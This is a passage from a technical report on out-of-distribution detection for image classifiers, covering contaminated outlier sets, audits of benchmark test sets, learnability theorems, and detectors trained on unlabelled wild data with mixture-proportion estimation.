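The ideal prediction is still $p_k^*(x) = d(x)\,P_{\text{in}}(k \mid x) + (1-d(x))/K$.

The figures below were calculated for this report from the formula, not measured on a trained network. The example has ten classes, $\lambda = 0.5$ and two inputs, each of which would certainly belong to one particular class if it were ID. The familiar input has zero density under the OOD distribution, so $\rho = 0$. The suspicious input is 16 times as likely under the OOD distribution as under the ID distribution, so $\rho = 16$.

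With a clean set ($\pi = 1$), the familiar input has $d = 1$ and a confidence of 1.00. The suspicious input has $d = 1/(1+8) = 0.111$ and a confidence of $0.111 + 0.889/10 = 0.20$. If only a tenth of the set is OOD, the familiar input has $d = 1/1.45 = 0.690$ and a confidence of 0.72, while the suspicious input has $d = 1/(1.45 + 0.8) = 0.444$ and a confidence of 0.50. The gap between them shrinks from 0.80 to 0.22. Other proportions give:

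| Share of the outlier set that is OOD | Confidence, familiar input | Confidence, suspicious input | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.13 |

Familiar inputs do very little harm when they make up a tenth of a set that developers have cleaned imperfectly. They matter much more in wild data, where they may be the large majority.

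Even at 5%, the familiar input still gets the higher confidence. For any $\pi$ above zero, $d(x)$ falls as $\rho(x)$ rises, so contamination weakens the signal but doesn't change the ideal ranking by $d$. A smaller gap is still a practical problem, because a network trained on limited data makes errors, and an error of 0.15 matters far more when the gap is 0.22 than when it is 0.80. The most probable class also stays the same in the ideal prediction, although real networks lose accuracy when they train on mixtures.

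Outlier Exposure can be an exception because its score combines $d$ with the classifier's confidence in a label. Suppose a blurred photograph of a pet has no OOD density, but its most likely class has a probability of only 0.55. With a clean set, the photograph's score is 0.55, above the suspicious input's 0.20. With a set that is one tenth OOD, the photograph's score falls to 0.41 and the suspicious input's rises to 0.50, so the detector ranks them in the wrong order.

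Energy-regularised training avoids this reversal because its ideal energy depends on $d$ alone, but the gap between the ideal energies of the familiar and the suspicious input still shrinks. With the CIFAR-10 margins of −23 and −5, these energies are −23.0 and −6.1 for a clean set, and −14.5 and −10.1 for a set that is one tenth OOD.

### Known classes in supposedly unfamiliar data

How clean collected outliers are in practice is an empirical question, and the best evidence comes from test sets. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, took 400 random images from each of the OOD test sets in common use for ImageNet-1K classifiers and looked for objects from the 1,000 known classes. They left out unclear images, which made up at most 6.7% of any sample. Some of their results:

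| Test set | Images showing a known object | Example: category in the test set, known class |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | hayfield, hay |
| Species | 57.0% | fungi, mushroom |
| COOD | 38.2% | orange tree, orange |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% | king vulture, vulture |
| Textures | 25.6% | honeycombed, honeycomb |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | pickle, cucumber |

Only two of the sets were nearly free of familiar images: OpenImage-O (4.9%), from which human labellers had removed such images, and a selection of plant species from the iNaturalist project (2.5%).

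The examples in the table are what Bitterwolf and colleagues call categorical contamination, in which a category of the test set coincides with a known class or falls within one. Comparing the two lists of categories should catch most of it. Incidental contamination is harder to find, because an image can show a known object even when its category doesn't overlap with a known class. Photographs in the category "sky" may show an aeroplane, those in "table knife" may include a plate, and "striped" images in Textures often show zebras. After an earlier team removed four overlapping categories from Textures, about 20% of the remaining images still showed known objects.

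These images inflate the measured miss rate. A detector that accepts 95% of familiar images will accept about 95% of those in Species, if they are typical of their classes, and each one will count as a miss. Familiar images make up 57% of the set, so the detector's FPR95 would be about 54% even if it caught every OOD image. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that more than 85% of the Species images one strong detector apparently missed contained a known object.

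Contamination also inflates the measured error of better detectors more than that of weaker ones. When the team removed the familiar images from their sample of Species, FPR95 fell by 25.6 points for the maximum softmax probability and by 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of the known classes.

The percentages do not apply to the CIFAR benchmarks used elsewhere in this literature, because a random photograph is much less likely to show one of CIFAR-10's ten kinds of object than one of ImageNet-1K's thousand. The audit did not cover outlier sets used for training, but it casts doubt on a common way of making them. Five of the audited sets came from ImageNet-21K, the large collection that contains ImageNet-1K, and between 20% and 53% of the images in each were familiar. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich made their ImageNet-22K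 outliers similarly, by removing classes by name from a larger collection. Their Tiny ImageNet classifier was trained on only 200 classes, so the contamination was probably lower, but this method would not have eliminated it.

Contamination in real collections is also less even than the mixture formula assumes. Suppose a tenth of an outlier set is familiar and all of it belongs to one of ten equally common classes. At a typical image of that class, the outlier density equals $P_{\text{in}}(x)$, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ the ideal confidence is 0.70. It would be 0.96 if the same number of familiar images were spread evenly over all ten classes. A single overlooked category, such as hayfields in a set of scenes, can therefore noticeably lower confidence on one class while the average over all classes remains high.

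Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that nobody can build a set that is both clean and challenging without checking the images by hand, because an automatic filter good enough for the job would already have solved OOD detection. Their own set, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), has 5,879 images in 64 classes. They inspected every image, with a network's top five predictions on screen to remind them of the 1,000 known classes, and discarded any that showed even part of a known object or that they could not decide on. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a larger hand-curated set for the same purpose, ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 images in 637 classes. Automatically collected outlier sets contain millions of images, so inspecting one in the same way would be a very large undertaking.

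### Images that the definitions treat differently

Checking images by hand requires a rule for what counts as familiar. One benchmark photograph shows a flying fox (a large bat, and not an ImageNet-1K class) with oranges in the background. A Vision Transformer, a strong modern network, recognised the oranges with enough confidence that the detector accepted the image, which the benchmark counted as a miss. ResNet-50, a weaker network, predicted "squirrel monkey" with so little confidence that the detector flagged the image, which the benchmark counted as a success.

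Bitterwolf and colleagues call an image OOD only if it contains no known object, even in the background, so by their definition the Vision Transformer was right. This definition makes sense if the system's job is to name something in the picture, but it fits other systems poorly. A road scene with several ordinary cars and an unrecognisable object in the lane would count as in-distribution, even though the system needs to warn the driver about that object.

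The same rule causes problems in training. Using the photograph as an outlier would lower the classifier's confidence on oranges. But if a developer removes every such image, the outlier set will never show unknown objects beside known ones, though the inputs to a deployed system probably will.

A pencil sketch of a dog belongs to a known class, so an outlier set containing it is not clean. But if all the training images are photographs, the sketch has almost no density under $P_{\text{in}}$, so the loss pushes the classifier towards uncertainty on the sketch and hardly at all towards the label "dog". The classifier learns to reject sketches, while its confidence on photographs of dogs should be largely unaffected. This may partly explain why Outlier Exposure reduced accuracy on altered images of known classes in the experiments of Li, Lu and colleagues, if their outliers included altered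 versions of known objects.

Whether an image counts as an outlier can depend on what a class name means. ImageNet's orangutan class has several keywords, one of which is the scientific name of the Bornean species. A Sumatran orangutan fits the ordinary word "orangutan" but not the scientific name. Bitterwolf and colleagues exclude such animals from NINCO because an OOD image should not fit any keyword of a known class. They include the northern elephant seal, whose differences from the known class "sea lion" include having no external ears. The set is clean in this respect, and the supports are disjoint in principle, but only a detector that has learned to use the ears can separate the two animals, and perhaps no detector can when the animal's head is under water.

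Garov and Chaudhuri doubt that it makes sense to ask for the right answer when an image could have come from either source, such as the black frame in the earlier table. Even someone who knew both distributions exactly could not be certain which one produced such an image, so a detector can only choose which error to risk.

### What a learner can do with ID data alone

Overlap of this last kind leads to impossibility theorems. Fang and colleagues study a learner that is trained on labelled ID data and no outliers. The learner succeeds if, as its training data grow, its error approaches the lowest error that any detector in the model class could achieve. It has to do so for every pair of distributions in some family. It also has to do so for every possible share of OOD inputs at test time, because the training data contain no information about that share.

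They prove that no learner can do this if the family includes a pair of overlapping distributions, provided the model class can bring the false alarm rate and the miss rate to zero separately. Nearly every model class meets this condition, since a detector that accepts everything raises no false alarms and one that flags everything has no misses.

An example with only two possible inputs, A and B, shows why. ID inputs are A or B with equal probability, and OOD inputs are always B. Accepting A is clearly right. For B, the better choice depends on how common OOD inputs are:

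| Share of OOD inputs | Error if the detector accepts B | Error if it flags B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The training data is the same in both cases, a long list of As and Bs, so the learner has to make the same choice in both. If it accepts B, its error at a 50% share is 0.25 higher than necessary. If it flags B, its error at a 10% share is 0.35 higher than necessary. If it chooses at random, its expected error is more than 0.14 higher than necessary in at least one case, whatever probabilities it uses. More training data would not help, because the existing data is already enough to determine the ID distribution.

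AUROC does not depend on the share of OOD inputs, so measuring it instead removes this obstacle, but the problem remains. Suppose the OOD inputs are either all A or all B. The learner gets an AUROC of 75% if it ranks the right one as less ID-like and 25% if it ranks the wrong one that way, but it cannot tell from ID data which is right. Fang and colleagues prove a corresponding impossibility theorem for AUROC.

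Disjoint supports do not by themselves make out-of-distribution detection possible. Fang and colleagues showed this for model classes of limited flexibility, and Garov and Chaudhuri extended the result to learners that can choose any detector and draw any number of training examples before stopping.

The proof uses numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose the learner has seen a thousand ID values in this range. There are gaps between them, and the ID distribution might skip a tiny interval inside one of these gaps. The OOD source might produce only a single value inside that interval. The supports are then disjoint and a perfect detector exists, but the learner cannot tell this situation from one in which ID values fill the whole range. If it accepts values in the gaps as ID, it may miss every OOD input. If it flags them as OOD, it may raise false alarms on nearly every ID input, since the observed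 points have zero total length. More data makes the gaps smaller, but the skipped interval can be even smaller.

Garov and Chaudhuri show that for any learner there is a pair of distributions with disjoint supports on which the learner's expected error is at least $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the share of OOD inputs. At a share of 10%, this bound is 0.09. A detector that accepts everything has an error of 0.10, so in the worst case even a very large amount of ID data lowers the error by at most 0.01.

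Learning becomes possible under further assumptions. In the following table, "learnable" means that the learner reaches any desired accuracy after some finite number of examples, and the last column concerns whether one number, fixed in advance, is enough for every distribution in the family:

| Assumed in addition to disjoint supports | Learnable? | With a number of examples fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
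| Nothing | No | No |
| A known minimum distance between the supports | Yes | If the ID support also has a known maximum size |
| A convex ID support | Only in one dimension | Only in one dimension |
| A convex ID support and an ID distribution with a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |
| A known limit on how sharply the ID density, or the OOD density, can change | Yes | If the ID support also has a known maximum size |

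When the minimum distance $\tau$ is known, the detector accepts any input within $\tau$ of a training example and flags the rest. By assumption, no OOD input lies within $\tau$ of an ID input, so the detector flags every OOD input. False alarms become rarer as training examples fill the ID region. In one dimension, with an ID region of length 1 and $\tau = 0.1$, Garov and Chaudhuri's bound requires about 2,400 examples to bring the error below 5% with 95% probability.

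The bound grows very fast with the number of dimensions, because it depends on how many small cubes of diameter $\tau$ are needed to cover the ID region. A CIFAR image has 3,072 numbers, and if the region is ten times as wide as $\tau$, the formula allows for roughly $10^{9353}$ cubes. Real photographs fill only a tiny part of that space, so the true requirement must be far smaller, but the theorem gives no practical guarantee for raw pixels. Distance-based detectors instead use a network's internal features, where familiar and unfamiliar images may lie further apart.

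A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If the ID support is convex, the learner can safely accept everything that lies between its training examples. This solves the problem in one dimension but can fail in two. Garov and Chaudhuri give the example of an ID distribution with nearly all its probability on the edge of a disc. A polygon with finitely many training examples as its corners touches the edge only at those corners, so the detector would flag almost every later ID input. Requiring the ID distribution to have a density rules this out, because the edge then has zero probability.

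Convexity is an implausible assumption for photographs, because the pixel-by-pixel average of two cat pictures is a double exposure, which few training sets contain. A minimum distance between inliers and outliers is more plausible. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that many benchmarks have one, and give ImageNet with ImageNet-O as an example. This is a poor example, since about a fifth of the ImageNet-O images examined in the audit showed ImageNet objects.

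These theorems show how little ID data alone can establish about where OOD inputs lie and how common they are. They don't show that outlier training needs disjoint supports, because the learner in them has no outliers. For future work, Garov and Chaudhuri propose giving the learner a batch of unlabelled test inputs, which it could use, for instance, to estimate the share of OOD inputs. In the two-point example, the batch would be enough to decide whether to flag B. If 55% of the batch are Bs, the implied OOD share is 10% and the learner should accept B. If 75% are Bs, the implied share is 50% and it should flag B.

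## What an unlabelled mixture can reveal

The batch of test inputs settled the two-point example only because every OOD input was already known to be a B. A deployed system lacks this information, but it can compare the batch with its labelled set of familiar inputs. If some kind of input is more common in the batch than in the labelled set, OOD inputs of that kind are probably arriving. This comparison is enough to rank inputs by how suspicious they are, but it cannot by itself show how many are OOD.

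### Wild data as a mixture

Katz-Samuels and colleagues describe wild data with the same kind of mixture as the contaminated outlier set of the previous section, a model that Huber introduced in 1964:

$$P_{\text{wild}} = (1-\pi)\,P_{\text{in}} + \pi\,P_{\text{out}}$$

The mixing proportion $\pi$ is the share of wild data that is OOD. The developers know neither $\pi$ nor $P_{\text{out}}$ and assume only that $\pi$ is above zero.

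The first term of the equation relies on the assumption that the ID inputs in the wild data have exactly the same distribution as the labelled training data. This does not follow from every wild input being either ID or OOD. Suppose the developers of a food classifier collected equal numbers of pizza and sushi photographs, but users mostly upload pizza. The wild data would then contain a larger share of pizza than the training data, and a detector trained to tell the two datasets apart could learn to flag pizza as OOD. The assumption also fails if known classes change in appearance after deployment.

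### Ranking inputs without knowing the proportion

Dividing the mixture equation by $P_{\text{in}}(x)$ gives

$$\frac{P_{\text{wild}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)} = (1-\pi) + \pi\,\rho(x), \qquad \rho(x) = \frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

The optimal rule for OOD detection thresholds $\rho(x)$, which the learner cannot compute because it has no sample from $P_{\text{out}}$. But the learner does have samples from both distributions on the left-hand side. The right-hand side is linear in $\rho$ with slope $\pi$, so when $\pi$ is above zero, ranking inputs by either ratio gives the same order.

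Suppose the food classifier receives three kinds of picture, and a tenth of the wild data is OOD. Some ID pictures are portraits of people holding a pizza, and some OOD pictures are close-ups of dishes outside the known classes.

| Kind of picture | Share of ID | Share of OOD | Share of wild data | $P_{\text{wild}}/P_{\text{in}}$ | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close-up | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.635 | 0.907 | 0.071 |
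| Table scene | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.240 | 0.960 | 0.6 |
| Portrait | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.125 | 2.5 | 16 |

The learner can measure the ID and wild shares, and their ratio ranks the three kinds correctly but compresses the differences between them. Table scenes are more than eight times as suspicious as close-ups by $\rho$, but their measurable ratios differ by only about 0.05.

For real images, a network can estimate the ratio by learning to distinguish labelled images from wild ones. As with a contaminated outlier set, the in-distribution images among the wild ones don't change the ideal ranking, because they add the same constant, $1-\pi$, to every ratio.

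In *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) built a theory of detection on this identity. They contrast it with the older approach of flagging whatever is rare among the ID data. That approach amounts to assuming that outliers are spread evenly, as does using PixelCNN++ before outlier training.

That assumption fails when outliers resemble the most common inputs. Suppose 80% of the OOD pictures are close-ups, 15% are table scenes and 5% are portraits. A detector based on rarity still flags portraits first, although close-ups now have the highest $\rho$ (1.14, against 1.0 for portraits). Close-ups make up 71% of the wild data instead of 70%, a difference that is detectable only in a large sample. Among 10,000 wild pictures, the excess is 100, about twice the typical chance variation of 46. Among 500, the excess is 5, about half the chance variation of about 10.

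### From a ranking to a detector

Let $R_0$ be a detector's false alarm rate, $R_1$ its miss rate and $R_{\text{wild}}$ the share of wild inputs it accepts. An accepted wild input is either an OOD input that the detector missed or an ID input that it rightly let through:

$$R_{\text{wild}} = \pi R_1 + (1-\pi)(1-R_0)$$

The developers can measure $R_{\text{wild}}$ and $R_0$ but not $R_1$. If they hold $R_0$ at a chosen value $\alpha$, the second term is constant, and the detector with the lowest $R_{\text{wild}}$ also has the lowest $R_1$. Among detectors with the same false-alarm rate on familiar inputs, the best one therefore flags the largest share of wild inputs.

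Blanchard and colleagues reduce novelty detection to Neyman-Pearson classification, which minimises one error rate while keeping the other within a limit, and which already has algorithms and guarantees. The labelled ID data form one class and the wild data form the other.

With $\alpha = 0.05$, a detector in the food example can flag every portrait. It then misses 20% of OOD inputs and accepts 87.5% of wild inputs. Flagging a random fifth of the table scenes instead raises as many false alarms, but misses 97% of OOD inputs and accepts 95.2% of wild inputs. The better detector is the one with the lower $R_{\text{wild}}$. Without the limit on false alarms, a detector that flags everything would have the lowest $R_{\text{wild}}$.

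In practice the limit is usually an inequality, $R_0 \le \alpha$, and then the argument needs another condition. Blanchard and colleagues assume that for every $\alpha$ the model class contains a detector whose false alarm rate is exactly $\alpha$ and whose miss rate is the lowest possible under the limit. The food example shows what can happen otherwise. Let $\alpha = 0.25$, and suppose the detector has to treat all pictures of one kind alike:

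| Flagged pictures | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Share of wild data accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.875 |
| Table scenes | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.760 |
| Portraits and a random 80% of table scenes | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.683 |

If only the options in the first two rows are available, minimising $R_{\text{wild}}$ selects the detector that flags table scenes, even though it is much worse than the other. It accepts fewer wild inputs only because it raises more false alarms. Allowing random decisions, as in the last row, solves this problem, and so does using a score that varies smoothly enough for a threshold to reach any false alarm rate.

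### The cost of rare outliers

The two detectors compared at $\alpha = 0.05$ differ by 0.77 in miss rate but only by 0.077 in $R_{\text{wild}}$. The learner sees the small difference, and any error it makes there becomes $1/\pi$ times as large in the miss rate. Blanchard and colleagues prove that if the false alarm rate exceeds its limit by at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$\text{excess miss rate} \le \frac{1}{\pi}\Big(\text{excess } R_{\text{wild}} + (1-\pi)\,\varepsilon\Big)$$

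where "excess" means the distance from the best achievable value. At $\pi = 0.05$ the factor is 20. An excess of one percentage point in $R_{\text{wild}}$ can add 20 points to the miss rate, and exceeding the false alarm limit by one point can add another 19.

For a model class of limited flexibility, sampling errors shrink roughly with the square root of the number of examples. If outliers become half as common, keeping the same guarantee therefore requires about four times as much data. The guarantee on false alarms has no factor of $1/\pi$, because labelled ID data are enough to check them.

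Katz-Samuels and colleagues extend the result to a smooth loss that can train a neural network, and the factor $1/\pi$ remains. Their bound depends on a measure of the network's flexibility, which they acknowledge tends to make such bounds uninformative for deep networks. They conjecture that constraints on training, such as a penalty on large weights, reduce the problem.

At $\pi = 0$, the wild data come from the same distribution as the labelled data, so they contain no information about outliers. A network trained to distinguish the two datasets can do no better than chance.

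Blanchard and colleagues tested the method on 18 small benchmark datasets with two classes each, using one class as ID and the other as OOD. Their ID-only detector estimated the density of the ID data, and their wild-data detector used the ratio of two such estimates. The unlabelled sample and the evaluation data did not overlap. AUROC in percent for six of the datasets:

| Dataset | ID data only | Wild, $\pi=0.5$ | Wild, $\pi=0.2$ | Wild, $\pi=0.1$ | Wild, $\pi=0$ |
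|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ionosphere | 25.6 | 92.6 | 69.5 | 61.8 | 52.0 |
| splice | 41.5 | 93.5 | 70.2 | 63.0 | 52.3 |
| waveform | 76.1 | 95.8 | 83.9 | 80.1 | 48.7 |
| banana | 92.4 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 89.1 | 54.0 |
| heart | 79.3 | 85.4 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 50.6 |
| thyroid | 98.5 | 96.6 | 88.9 | 78.6 | 59.0 |

Using wild data beat using ID data alone on 14 of the 18 datasets at $\pi = 0.5$, on eight at $\pi = 0.2$ and on seven at $\pi = 0.1$. The gains are largest where the ID-only detector does worse than chance. This happens on ionosphere, for example, because its outliers lie where ID inputs are dense. The losses at low $\pi$ are due in large part to small samples. In the smallest datasets, a 10% share meant fewer than ten OOD examples.

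Blanchard and colleagues also propose a hybrid that adds artificial, evenly spread points to the wild data. If real outliers are plentiful, they outweigh the artificial points, and if there are none, the detector falls back on flagging rare inputs. Hybrids had the best average ranks at $\pi = 0.1$ and $\pi = 0.2$. On the heart data at $\pi = 0.1$, adding as many artificial points as there were wild ones raised the AUROC from 59.3% to 77.8%, still slightly below the ID-only detector.

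### Different mixtures behind the same data

Ranking inputs and choosing the best detector at a given false alarm rate do not require the value of $\pi$. Finding out how well that detector works does. Solving the equation for $R_{\text{wild}}$ gives

$$R_1 = \frac{R_{\text{wild}} - (1-\pi)(1-R_0)}{\pi}$$

and the answer depends heavily on $\pi$. Take the detector that flags only portraits. Each row of the following table is a possible explanation of the same ID and wild shares:

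| $\pi$ | OOD shares: close-ups, table scenes, portraits | Miss rate | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.093 | 0, 0.142, 0.858 | 14% | 64% |
| 0.1 | 0.05, 0.15, 0.80 | 20% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 0.57, 0.23, 0.20 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 0.635, 0.24, 0.125 | 87.5% | 100% |

No amount of data can distinguish these rows, because they all produce the same two distributions. In the last row, every wild input is OOD, and the OOD source produces many pictures that look like food photographs. *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) gives the general algebra. In any valid explanation, one can move part of the ID share into the OOD distribution and adjust $\pi$ to compensate.

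One cannot go below $\pi = 0.093$ in the example, as the OOD share of close-ups would become negative. To make $\pi$ identifiable, Blanchard and colleagues choose this smallest value. The corresponding $P_{\text{out}}$ contains no hidden share of $P_{\text{in}}$: it is impossible to write it as

$$P_{\text{out}} = (1-\gamma)\,Q + \gamma\,P_{\text{in}}$$

for any distribution $Q$ and any $\gamma$ above zero. Later work calls such a $P_{\text{out}}$ irreducible with respect to $P_{\text{in}}$. The OOD distribution that generated the example is not irreducible, since about 7% of it is a copy of the ID distribution ($0.05/0.70 = 0.071$). Assuming irreducibility therefore gives 0.093 instead of the true 0.1.

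Irreducibility is a much weaker condition than disjoint supports. It only requires $\rho(x)$ to come arbitrarily close to zero somewhere among the ID inputs. If OOD pictures were never close-ups, $\pi$ would be identifiable even if OOD and ID pictures overlapped on table scenes and portraits. Two bell curves of equal width and different centres overlap everywhere, but each is irreducible with respect to the other because its ratio to the other approaches zero far out on one side.

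*Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey, lists several assumptions of intermediate strength. One requires some function to pick out a region containing only examples of the labelled class. Its inventors called this "separability". The survey reasonably considers the name confusing, because the word already has many other meanings.

For OOD detection, irreducibility seems a mild assumption. If OOD inputs belong to none of the known classes, there should be some clear photographs of pizza that no OOD source would produce. The assumption that the familiar part of the wild data matches the training data is more likely to fail.

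### Estimating the proportion

Learning from positive and unlabelled examples, or PU learning, uses the same two samples, with the labelled ID inputs as the positives and the wild data as the unlabelled examples. PU researchers often want the probability that an unlabelled example is positive, which depends on the mixing proportion. Some methods that Blanchard and colleagues review assume this proportion is known, and another assumes a sampling scheme from which it can be determined. Their own reduction doesn't need the proportion because it fixes the false alarm rate.

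When developers do need $\pi$, any detector gives them a lower bound. Since $R_1$ cannot be negative, $R_{\text{wild}}$ is at least $(1-\pi)(1-R_0)$, and so

$$\pi \ge 1 - \frac{R_{\text{wild}}}{1-R_0}$$

In the food example, a detector that flags only portraits gives $1 - 0.875/0.95 = 0.079$. One that accepts only close-ups gives $1 - 0.635/0.70 = 0.093$, the smallest valid value. The best bound comes from the most clearly familiar inputs. But a narrower group contains fewer examples, so its measured share is noisier. Blanchard and colleagues account for this noise in a lower confidence bound that converges to $\pi$ under irreducibility.

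Even under irreducibility, any estimator can converge arbitrarily slowly in the worst case, as *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (2021) points out. For example, if an OOD source avoids only a region that contains one in a million ID inputs, the learner would need an enormous sample to notice. Blanchard and colleagues also prove that, unless the inputs take only finitely many values, no useful upper confidence bound on $\pi$ can hold for every distribution, so a learner can use wild data to prove that OOD inputs are present but not to rule them out.

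A lower bound is still useful to an operator, because it limits the share of flags that are wrong:

$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,R_0}{1-R_{\text{wild}}}$$

For the detector that flags portraits, this share is at most $0.05/0.125 = 40\%$ even if the operator knows nothing about $\pi$, and at most 36% if $\pi$ is at least 0.093. The miss rate, however, could be anywhere from 14% to 87.5%.

*Semi-supervised multiple testing* (2021) aims to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. The tests for different wild inputs are not independent, because they all use the same familiar sample. A simple remedy is to divide the permitted rate by $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1m$ for $m$ wild inputs, but with 1,000 inputs this would lower a 10% limit to about 1.3%. Giving each wild input its own part of the familiar sample also works in principle, but 10,000 familiar examples would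 then leave only ten for each test. The paper rejects both remedies as unsatisfactory.

Stronger assumptions make $\pi$ easier to estimate. *A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2019) assumes that some region contains ID inputs but no OOD inputs, so $P_{\text{wild}}/P_{\text{in}}$ equals $1-\pi$ there. *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data* (2016) allows for some mistakes in the labelled sample. Among the possible explanations of the data, it chooses the one that makes the two underlying distributions as different as possible. *Supervised Contamination Detection, with Flow Cytometry Application* (2024) studies contamination in flow cytometry, a technique for measuring individual cells.

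### Rejecting unfamiliar and doubtful inputs together

The plug-in estimator of Narasimhan and colleagues does need $\pi$, because it weighs two reasons for rejecting an input against each other. The input may be OOD, or it may be a familiar one that the classifier is likely to mislabel. Let $c_{\text{in}}$ be the cost of rejecting an ID input, $c_{\text{out}}$ the cost of accepting an OOD input, and $1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}}$ the cost of accepting an ID input and labelling it wrongly. Rejecting $x$ has an expected cost proportional to $c_{\text{in}}P_{\text{in}}(x)$. Accepting it has one proportional to

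$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\,P_{\text{in}}(x)\big(1-\max_y P_{\text{in}}(y \mid x)\big) + c_{\text{out}}\,P_{\text{out}}(x)$$

The best rule chooses the cheaper action. After division by $P_{\text{in}}(x)$, it rejects $x$ when

$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\big(1-\max_y P_{\text{in}}(y \mid x)\big) + c_{\text{out}}\,\rho(x) > c_{\text{in}}$$

With $c_{\text{in}} = 0.2$ and $c_{\text{out}} = 0.1$, wrong labels have a cost of 0.7, and four pictures from the food example would fare as follows:

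| Picture | Top class probability if ID | $\rho$ | Cost from wrong labels | Cost from OOD | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred dish | 0.55 | 0 | 0.315 | 0 | Reject |
| Portrait | 0.99 | 16 | 0.007 | 1.6 | Reject |
| Clear table scene | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.035 | 0.06 | Accept |
| Doubtful table scene | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.175 | 0.06 | Reject |

Neither cost alone would be enough to reject the doubtful table scene, but their sum is 0.235.

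To apply the rule, Narasimhan and colleagues train a network with two objectives. One is ordinary classification of the labelled data, which supplies the class probabilities. The other is to tell labelled inputs from wild ones, which supplies an estimate of $P_{\text{wild}}/P_{\text{in}}$. They then undo the effect of the mixture:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{\pi}\left(\frac{P_{\text{wild}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)} - (1-\pi)\right)$$

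For portraits this gives $(2.5-0.9)/0.1 = 16$, the correct value. A wrong value of $\pi$ would change the scale of $\rho$ but not the ranking. The scale matters when the rule adds $\rho$ to another term. If the developers believed that $\pi$ was 0.05, they would compute a $\rho$ of 0.2 for table scenes. The total for the doubtful table scene would then fall to 0.195, and the system would accept it.

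Narasimhan and colleagues limit the total share of inputs the system rejects, which they consider more natural for a user to specify. The reduction of Blanchard and colleagues, which fixes the false alarm rate, works only when the limit applies to ID inputs alone, so it would not remove the need for $\pi$ here.

They estimate $\pi$ from an extra set of "strictly inlier" examples, familiar inputs that the OOD source could never produce. For each of these, $\rho$ is zero and $P_{\text{wild}}/P_{\text{in}}$ equals $1-\pi$, so the network's average estimate over the set should be close to $1-\pi$. They suggest building the set from prototypical training examples or from a random subset of the ID data. In their experiments, they held out a random 5% of the ID test images.

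These choices are not equivalent. In the food example, averaging over close-ups alone gives 0.907, and hence $\pi = 0.093$. Averaging over random ID pictures gives

$$0.70 \times 0.907 + 0.25 \times 0.96 + 0.05 \times 2.5 = 1.0$$

and hence $\pi = 0$, at which point the correction divides by zero. Random ID data give the right answer only if OOD inputs never fall where ID inputs occur, which brings back the assumption of disjoint supports. House numbers and CIFAR photographs probably come close to satisfying it. A deployed system with less distinct outliers would need the prototypical examples.

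Narasimhan and colleagues tested the estimator with CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, using half of its training images as labelled data and the other half to build the wild data. Their measure combines both kinds of error among the accepted inputs, with a weight of 0.75 on accepted OOD inputs and 0.25 on mislabelled ID ones, and summarises the result over all rejection rates. Lower is better. In the following experiment, $\pi$ was 0.1 and the OOD inputs in the wild data came from the same dataset as those in the test:

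| OOD dataset | Maximum softmax probability | Energy | Outlier Exposure on wild data | Plug-in, ID data only | Plug-in, wild data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.313 | 0.250 | 0.245 | 0.196 | 0.221 |
| Places365 | 0.287 | 0.232 | 0.245 | 0.210 | 0.199 |
| LSUN | 0.325 | 0.284 | 0.254 | 0.226 | 0.209 |
| LSUN-Resize | 0.300 | 0.247 | 0.241 | 0.223 | 0.215 |
| Textures | 0.402 | 0.389 | 0.264 | 0.318 | 0.218 |
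| OpenImages | 0.281 | 0.243 | 0.255 | 0.222 | 0.225 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.267 | 0.231 | 0.239 | 0.227 | 0.205 |

The ID-only plug-in in the table uses the same rule but replaces $\rho$ with an existing OOD score based on the size of the network's internal features. It does surprisingly well. Using wild data gives better results in five of the seven rows, but the margin is wide only on Textures. Much of the advantage over the older methods therefore seems to come from combining the two reasons for rejection rather than from the wild data.

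The wild-data version did worse when the test outliers came from a different source than the training outliers. In ten such tests, with two sources of training outliers and five test sets, an ID-only version of the plug-in beat it seven times. Narasimhan and colleagues attribute this to poor estimates of $\rho$. For OOD detection alone, the estimator also did worse than a network trained on the same data with an added reject class. On a half-and-half mixture of CIFAR-100 and 300K Random Images, its false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs averaged 58.2% over five test sets, compared with 50.7% for the network.

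Their ImageNet experiments used no wild data, so they tested the rule but not the correction for the mixture. They also showed how much the rule depends on a good estimate of $\rho$. With faces as the OOD inputs, the plug-in based on feature size scored 0.337, while SIRC, an earlier method that multiplies the two signals instead of adding them, scored 0.248 with the same inputs to its formula.

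## Training a detector by constrained optimisation

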